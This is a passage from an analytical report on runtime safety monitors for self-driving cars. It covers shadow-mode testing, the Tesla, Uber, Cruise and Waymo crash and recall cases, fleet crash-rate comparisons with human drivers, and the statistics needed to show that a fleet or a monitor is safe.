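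If the car cannot resolve a problem, it alerts the remote centre, and a human operator takes over responsibility. The operator sees the car's camera and lidar data and can change its driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive it remotely or send someone to help. The car's system takes over again once the operator confirms the problem is solved. This arrangement suits a car that has already stopped or slowed down, but it would be too slow for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. In fog, the operator would also see the same obscured camera images.

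The trial took place in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, with two staged hazards:

- **A box with a picture of a car on it.** The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the monitored area, the function monitor triggered an emergency stop.
- **A person lying in the car's path.** The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recording. At the next encounter the network recognised a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm.

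The researchers report "extensive vehicle testing" in the abstract, but they describe their evaluation as initial and qualitative and give no number of runs, driving time or false-alarm rate. They tested each monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the simpler perception program. The person on the ground would have been a good test of that switch, since someone lying down may not fit a cylinder meant for pedestrians.

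The tests also included no runs with the monitors switched off, so it is unclear whether the emergency stops depended on them. The camera network had reported a truck in the road, so an ordinary planner might have braked for the box anyway. The retraining result has a similar weakness, because the second encounter repeated the scene on which the network had just been trained. A fair test would use other people in other positions and record whether the car stops for them, since the car relies on the planner to stop when the anomaly monitor raises no alarm.

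### How few trials there are

Two searches of a preprint archive, one for papers since June 2024 and one for papers since January 2025, found no other clear trial of a perception monitor on a vehicle. The searches did not cover news or company reports, so other trials may well exist.

Both safeWahr trials demonstrated detection, and one also included a response by the vehicle. Neither trial measured how often detection or response succeeded, and neither included a comparison without the monitor. Pek's runs with a BMW give better evidence of a safe response, but they tested a check on planned manoeuvres.

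Recent work elsewhere has not filled this gap. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) checks whether the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving program, stays within the limits of a verified model, but its experiments use simulators. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports closed-loop driving by a full-size car and includes a safety-monitoring layer, but it mainly tests whether a driving policy trained in the CARLA simulator works on a real vehicle.

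### Shadow mode

Shadow mode, which some researchers call silent testing, is much safer than a trial in which the component controls the car, and can cover far more driving. Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, use it to look for dangerous situations that nobody anticipated. A typical process has five steps:

1. The component receives live sensor data but cannot control the vehicle. The research vehicle in *EDGAR* (2023) has a "ghost mode", in which the sensors and computers are on but electronically separated from the steering and brakes.
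2. The car temporarily stores the sensor data, the component's output and what the driver does. It can't keep everything, because the sensors in the safeWahr project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre.
3. Software on board looks for disagreements. If the driver brakes hard while the silent planner would have continued at 50 km/h, the car saves the seconds before and after. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists other triggers, such as unusual speeds or turning rates and searches for particular content.
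4. The maker selects useful recordings on its servers and labels them. The overview describes automatic tagging, and people can check or correct the labels. Another option, described in *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023), is to use the driver's own decisions as the training signal. This costs less but treats the driver as correct.
5. Engineers retrain the component, test it in simulation and install the new version.

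A disagreement between the driver and the system is a reason to review the event, but it doesn't prove the system wrong. The driver may have braked for a parking space or made the mistake. Errors that the driver and the system share are a worse problem, because they cause no disagreement and may never reach anyone who could label them.

Suppose a silent detector and a reference system pass 1,000 pedestrians, with these invented results:

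| | Reference detects the pedestrian | Reference misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Silent detector detects the pedestrian | 940 | 10 |
| Silent detector misses the pedestrian | 20 | 30 |

The detector misses 50 pedestrians, but the comparison reveals only 20 of them because both systems miss the other 30. An engineer who counted disagreements would put the detector's miss rate at about 2% when it is 5%. If the two systems failed independently, they would share only about two misses. The other 28 shared misses come from common causes, such as fog or dark clothing.

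In 2016, a Tesla driving with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, crashed after failing to detect a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. According to Aslam and colleagues, the driver did not notice the lorry either, and Tesla announced shadow mode in response to the crash. Had Autopilot been running silently that day, its decision would have matched the driver's until the collision, so comparing the two would not have revealed the failure beforehand.

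The maker has to label some randomly chosen recordings to find shared errors, including recordings in which nothing seemed wrong. Finding rare errors this way takes a lot of labelling. If an error occurs in one frame out of 100,000, people would have to check about 300,000 random frames for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If CUBICS used shadow-mode data with labels only from disagreements, its estimates would be too favourable.

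### What a silent intervention would have caused

Suppose a silent monitor in the example car requests braking at 4 m/s², but the human driver continues at 50 km/h and passes the pedestrian safely. The safe outcome does not prove that the alarm was false. The pedestrian may have waited at the kerb because the car did not slow down, and might have stepped out if it had.

After two seconds of braking, the car would have been 8 metres further back and travelling at about 21 km/h. The recording shows the street from a different position, and the driver behind never had to react. The recording therefore can't show whether the braking would have protected the pedestrian, made no difference or caused a rear-end collision.

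Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, propose continuing the recorded scene in a simulator. Their method estimates what the surrounding drivers intend and simulates how they would react to the silent function. This is a reasonable way to examine an alarm, but the outcome depends on how the simulated drivers behave. The paper's results cover the recognition of drivers' intentions and the rating of dangerous situations, so they do not show that the simulated reactions match real ones.

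Silent testing can also hide errors that build up. If a lane-keeping network always steers slightly too far left, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and each comparison between the network's steering and the driver's shows only a tiny difference. With the network in control, the car could drift out of its lane. In the Donkey Car study, the steering angles in the simulator and on the physical track were statistically indistinguishable, but the car's position in the lane differed.

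Shadow mode is better suited to measuring how often a monitor would intervene in real traffic. A maker could count a perception monitor's interventions while a human drives, as Pek and Althoff did with their check on planned manoeuvres, but over thousands of hours. It could then reject a monitor that raised too many alarms before letting it control the brakes. To measure the benefit of the remaining monitors, the maker would still have to let them brake, starting on a closed track.

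## What crashes, recalls and investigations show about runtime checks

Crashes and traffic violations on public roads show what the whole vehicle did, which shadow mode does not. Investigators can sometimes work out from them which check failed.

In the United States, much of this evidence comes from two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and investigates possible defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and makes recommendations. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles must describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, even if the remedy is only a software update.

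### Hazards that the software did not recognise

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system rather than an ADS, because a human has to watch the road and take over when it fails. The case is still useful because NHTSA is investigating FSD's runtime monitor, the software that should detect when camera images have become too poor to rely on.

Tesla introduced this monitor in mid-2021, when it began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA also learned of more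 such crashes from Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The poor visibility had probably disabled both the detector and the monitor.

A human driver needs the warning early. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 108 km/h, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car travels 45 metres during the reaction time and another 56 while braking, so the warning has to come at least 3.4 seconds before the collision, or earlier if the driver was looking at a phone.

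Tesla began working on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result, because the update would not necessarily have prevented those three, and the other six would presumably have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

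NHTSA (2026) then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections for two versions of the monitor. The agency also asked how long the monitor takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue the alert.

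In its questions about false alarms, NHTSA asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the monitor miss more real problems. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer that question. The agency has not yet published a finding from its engineering analysis on whether the monitor is defective.

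Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when the company's robotaxis, which drive without human supervision, passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more robotaxis entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says that in the May events the software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard, but it does not say how many cars each cause applies to.

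Waymo's remedy included better recognition of construction zones and a lower speed whenever the car detects that it may be in one. The company also improved how it identifies planned closures in advance. This helps because it does not depend on the car recognising a sign, but it does not cover unannounced closures.

### A pedestrian whom the software identified too late

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator on board to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report:

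| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Changed to "other" and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Changed back to "bicycle", now in the car's path, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

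The sensors had therefore detected her in good time. But whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. In this crash, the delay used up almost all the time that was left. Requiring several flagged frames in a row before a monitor gives a warning involves the same compromise, because it reduces false alarms but delays the response.

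At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at 72 km/h. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 29 metres. At 1.2 seconds, it was too late to stop, but the same braking would have cut the speed at which the car hit her from 63 km/h to roughly 27 km/h.

The Volvo also had its own emergency-braking system, which Uber had disabled while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. This is one of the few published estimates of how a particular check would have changed a real crash, although it comes from the car's manufacturer.

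The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators. Uber later removed the one-second delay, began keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and left Volvo's emergency brake switched on.

### Hazards that the software detected but answered unsafely

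On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software detected the impact but classified it as a side collision. The programmed response was to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres.

The engineering firm Exponent, which reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's cameras still showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not track her. Checking the space around and beneath the car before it moved might have prevented the second part of the accident. The crash shows why a car should not begin this kind of minimal risk manoeuvre automatically after every collision.

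Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep the cars stopped after a collision like this one. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation.

An empty Waymo car made a different mistake on 20 April 2026. On a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, it detected water that might be too deep to cross, and it slowed down but kept driving, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down is a reasonable response to fog, but a slower car can still lose control in deep water.

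American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In the school-bus recall, Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a change to the software that predicts what other road users will do, the car's software could wrongly classify it as blocking the bus, and the feature then made it move.

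That feature had caused no such problem before the August 2025 update. An engineer who reviewed only the changed component could easily have missed the problem, because the prediction software affected a rule in another part of the system. Tools that trace changes through a safety case would find the problem only if someone had recorded that connection.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in one, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Waymo points out that no collisions occurred and that its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. But the law requires drivers to wait because a child can step out from in front of a bus with very little warning.

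In a fourth case, on 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo car obeyed a signal to stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news site's summary of the recall filing.

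NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) appears to describe the same crash. It records a collision in Austin at 8 mph (13 km/h), with damage but no reported injuries. The software should have kept the instruction in force until someone cancelled it, or at least until the software had a clear view of where the officer had been standing.

Many of the monitors that researchers test would have flagged little in these Waymo cases. The cars had detected the bus, the water and the officer, so a monitor for missed objects might not have raised an alarm. A collision check like RSS could allow a car to pass a stopped school bus when nobody is in view, or to enter a flooded lane, unless engineers had added rules for those situations.

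### Cars that stopped when they could have gone on

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

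A small queue can grow quickly in these conditions. To use invented figures, if remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour. Each car is following a cautious rule, but together they can block a street that a fire engine needs.

Waymo had used the confirmation requests successfully in smaller power cuts. After the larger one, it said it would give its cars information about the outage so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. Sending fewer requests shortens the queue but removes a human check from some crossings, so Waymo would need to show that its cars make those crossings safely without one.

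The table groups the cases by what went wrong. Tesla appears twice because some alerts were missing and others came too late.

| What went wrong | Case | Check or rule involved | Did it trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard not detected | Tesla FSD (driver assistance) | Camera-degradation monitor | No |
| Hazard not detected | Waymo, Phoenix construction zones | Recognition of closure signs | No |
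| Detected too late | Tesla FSD (driver assistance) | Camera-degradation monitor | Just before the crash |
| Detected too late | Uber, with a human operator | One-second check before braking | Yes, and it delayed the braking |
| Answered unsafely | Cruise | Collision detection | Yes, with the wrong type of collision |
| Answered unsafely | Waymo, flooded road | Detection of deep water | Yes, but the car only slowed |
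| Answered unsafely | Waymo, school buses | Stopping for the bus | Yes, but the car moved too early |
| Answered unsafely | Waymo, police officer | Stopping for a hand signal | Yes, but the car moved too early |
| Needless stopping | Waymo, power cut | Confirmation by remote staff | Yes, too often for the staff to keep up |

Waymo's Bay Area construction-zone cases are not included here because the company's filing does not separate cars that failed to recognise the zone from cars that gave priority to another hazard.

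In seven of the nine rows, the software reacted to the hazard in some way, but the failure was in the timing or the response. These cases are not a representative sample, so the proportion means little. But they suggest that research on monitors leaves out an important part of the problem, since much of it doesn't cover what happens after the alarm.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. The agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. It told developers to focus on the problem immediately and announced meetings to hear their solutions.

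NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", which is safety engineers' term for a system that cannot handle a situation even though none of its parts has broken. A monitor that checks for faulty cameras or computers would therefore detect no fault. NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

The letter does not give the number of incidents or enough detail about any of them to tell whether the car missed a flare or detected it but did not respond to it. It also names no company and sets no performance standard, as the law firm Holland & Knight notes in an article published by Mondaq (2026). The letter is good evidence that the problem occurs repeatedly, but it is not enough to compare developers or calculate a failure rate.

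In November, a Waymo car on a freeway near San Francisco tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The day before, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone.

In a similar-looking crash in October, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), so the crash cannot yet count as evidence about any of Tesla's runtime checks.

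### Whether the repairs worked

Waymo's recalls also provide some evidence about the slower kinds of dynamic assurance:

| Problem | First event listed | First restriction on driving | Software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After a review began on 20 April | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in May 2026 |
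| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

Waymo restricted its cars much faster than it repaired their software. On the day of the flood incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This is a real example of a company narrowing its operational design domain (ODD) in response to an event on the road. The software updates that Waymo has completed took eight weeks to six months from the first listed event.

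The first restriction was not always enough. Waymo limited freeway driving after the April events in Phoenix and lifted the limits after taking steps to improve how its cars responded to closures, but the seven cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes in May.

In the school bus case, Waymo's field monitoring found the first known event, which had not led to a citation. In October 2025, its engineers investigated an increase in the rate at which the company's cars passed buses with the stop arm extended, and found the cause. A safety performance indicator should lead engineers to defects in this way. Waymo's filing does not mention a threshold or a safety case, so it is unclear whether the company used either.

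NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the school-bus update had worked, because "a majority of incidents" had occurred after it, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Violations therefore continued after the update, but they may still have become less frequent, since the period before it was only about two months and the period after it almost a year. For example, if there had been 20 violations in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve (invented figures), 60% would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. A proper comparison would divide violations by the number of school buses the cars met in each period. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but a citation also depends on someone reporting the violation.

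The freeway problem also recurred after Waymo resumed freeway driving with the new software on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had 11 incidents in closed lanes, without collisions or injuries, according to Rivers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too.

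On 19 November, Waymo filed recalls over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. It was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The hand-signal update is too recent to judge.

These incidents tend to cluster by date. Of the 24 events or vehicles listed in the recalls for construction zones and closed lanes, 15 fall on three dates: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 15 should not count as independent failures. If the operator noticed the first car entering a closed lane, it could route the others away from that stretch of road, provided they were far enough behind. The filings do not give the times needed to tell whether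 this was possible.

### What the public records leave out

Outsiders usually depend on the maker to learn what its software detected. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire response, so there is no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns data on eight more reported incidents. Companies have legitimate trade secrets, but confidentiality means the public may learn that a monitor failed without learning its threshold or false-alarm rate.

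Tesla's own data may also be incomplete. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

Recall filings contain short explanations written by the company. The form has a field for any warning that can occur, and Waymo left it empty in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. That field may be intended mainly for signs an owner would notice, so leaving it empty does not prove that there was no internal alarm. But Waymo did not report in these filings that a separate monitor had raised an alarm, or that it had looked for such an alarm and found none.

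Ongoing investigations may provide more detail. The NTSB is examining an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, along with similar incidents there. Both federal agencies are investigating a crash that month in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Even complete public records of a monitor's failures would not show how good it is, because they leave out the crashes it prevented. Suppose a monitor has failed ten times. It missed 0.1% of the dangerous situations it faced if it prevented 9,990 crashes, but half of them if it prevented only ten.

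A monitor's successes would be harder for makers to count than its failures, because when it makes a car brake and no crash follows, someone has to judge whether the car would otherwise have crashed. A maker could have independent reviewers examine recordings from before and after a random sample of interventions, and publish how many the reviewers considered necessary. As with shadow mode, it would also have to check some drives in which the monitor raised no alarm.

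## What fleet crash statistics can and cannot prove

Investigations of single crashes can show how a check failed, but not how often a fleet crashes per mile. Waymo publishes the most complete crash-rate figures. Its latest comparison runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

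### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police.

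| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as known, so they account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

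Some of the city figures are based on very little data. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) analyses crashes from 2021 to 2024. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The researchers read the companies' accounts of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate,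 with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

That judgement is subjective, but it was reasonably consistent with other information in the reports. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". Teoh and colleagues also counted all the "maybe" crashes against Waymo.

Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers. This figure excludes seven crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If all seven had injured someone, the reduction would be about 72%.

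In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the estimated human crash rates differ considerably. For San Francisco, the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues gives 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's gives 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own human benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one. The direction of the result is therefore much more reliable than its size.

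Rear-end crashes matter most for runtime monitors, since a false alarm that makes the car brake can cause one. They account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The company reports a 48% reduction in rear-end crashes, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so there may be no difference. Neither analysis shows how often the Waymo car had braked for something that wasn't there.

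### What the comparison leaves out

Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. In an insurance study over 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the gap. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

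Empty cars lower the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of more severe crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes.

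Koopman has also said that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). He has a point, because the comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or blocks an ambulance, adds nothing to the total, and the closed freeway lanes are outside the comparison entirely.

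Critics can get the data wrong too. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* put Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries at 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Gothamist reported that the researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data (Nessen, 2026).

For other operators, the public has crash counts but no rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including crashes during drives with a human supervisor. Neither company published the mileage needed to calculate rates.

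Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the types of crash. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' accounts of their crashes into the categories of a national sample of human crashes. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions. Comparing shares can't show whether any operator crashes less often than human drivers. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes even under the broader of Jang's two definitions, so the result is weak evidence about other operators.

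### A low crash rate has many possible causes

A good crash record is evidence for the whole service: the learned models, monitors, maps, remote staff, choice of roads and decision to keep cars out of bad weather. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely.

A fleet's crash record is weak evidence of how well any one part of the system works, because different combinations of parts can produce the same crash rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that three fleets crash whenever a dangerous error goes uncaught. In the first, the driving software makes ten dangerous errors per million miles and the monitor catches 90% of them. In the second, the software makes two and the monitor catches half. In the third, the software makes one and there is no monitor. All three fleets crash once per million miles.

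Unlike CUBICS, Waymo also doesn't break its published rates down by weather, and data on how many miles humans drive in each type of weather or at each hour is hard to find. A monitor could therefore fail in fog without the figures showing it.

### How far a fleet must drive

If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the fleet needs to drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5%:

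m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

For one death per 100 million miles, a common round figure for American drivers, this gives about 300 million miles. The requirement rises to about 474 million miles if one death occurs, and to 630 million if two occur.

Koopman made the same calculation when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, and concluded that it would take about 20 years. That estimate is out of date because Waymo has grown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the company added about 100 million in the following six months. At that pace, it would drive 300 million miles in a year and a half. But the formula applies only if there are no deaths in those miles, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect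 a statistically significant difference in deaths.

The mileage needed depends on how crashes are counted. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Against that benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower. The human rate is higher than the round figure partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. This is the right comparison for a fleet because its record also includes every crash that involves one of its cars.

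### How many errors a monitor must catch

The same reasoning applies to a monitor, with dangerous errors in place of miles. If a monitor catches 99% of them, the chance that it catches n in a row is 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence that it catches at least 99%, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The monitor therefore has to detect 299 independent errors without missing any. If it misses one, the required total rises to 473, with no further misses. A claim of 99.9% requires 2,995 errors without a miss.

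Finding out whether the monitor works takes longer as the driving software improves. If the software makes one dangerous error per 100,000 miles, collecting 299 errors takes about 30 million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in about two months. If retraining cuts the rate to one error per million miles, the same test takes about 300 million miles. Simulations by Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may also be harder to catch.

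Errors with a shared cause, like those of the seven Waymo cars in the closed lanes, count as roughly one test. If 299 errors came from only 60 separate causes, and the monitor caught them all, the evidence would support a catch rate of about 95%, not 99%.

Engineers also need a way to find errors without relying on the monitor. If they learn of an error only when the monitor flags it, their list will contain only errors it caught, and they will calculate a catch rate of 100% however many it missed.

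### What an update does to the evidence

Both calculations assume that the system stays the same while it collects miles. Koopman calls this assumption wildly favourable, since an update can introduce a new defect, as one of Waymo's did in the school-bus case.

If a company with Waymo's mileage released a new version every two months, each version would drive about 33 million miles. If there were no deaths in that distance, the company could claim only that the version's death rate was below nine per 100 million miles, a limit several times higher than the rate for human drivers.

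Waymo pools crash data from all its versions. It says that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying safety features such as emergency braking have long pooled data across versions and even manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's average effect to date, but a pooled rate changes slowly when crashes become more frequent. If the rate of injury crashes had doubled over the last 17 million miles, about a month of driving, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles. Waymo accepts that the safety of a new release is a separate question, which it answers with tests before release and a safety case.

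### Conservative Bayesian inference

A maker has evidence besides miles driven, such as simulation, track tests and the record of the previous version. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include this evidence, but the assessor has to state how likely every possible crash rate was beforehand, and nobody knows enough to do that. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one limited statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most one death per billion miles". The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer.

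For a fleet without deaths, that distribution is easy to find. Call the assessor's confidence θ, the very low rate ε and the rate the maker wants to claim r. The least favourable distribution puts θ at exactly ε, the worst rate the statement allows, and everything else just above r, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After m miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than r is at least

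θe^(−εm) / [θe^(−εm) + (1 − θ)e^(−rm)]

With ε at one death per billion miles and r at one per 100 million, 95% confidence requires these distances:

| Prior confidence in one death per billion miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 70% | 233 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence greatly reduces the driving required, but the assessor has to defend it. In the last row, the maker has assumed its conclusion, and the miles add nothing. A claim of one death per billion miles is far beyond what 83 million miles could test, so the 90% would have to rest on simulation and engineering arguments, and would inherit their weaknesses. With even odds, the method requires more driving than the simple formula because it assumes the worst about everything the assessor did not specify.

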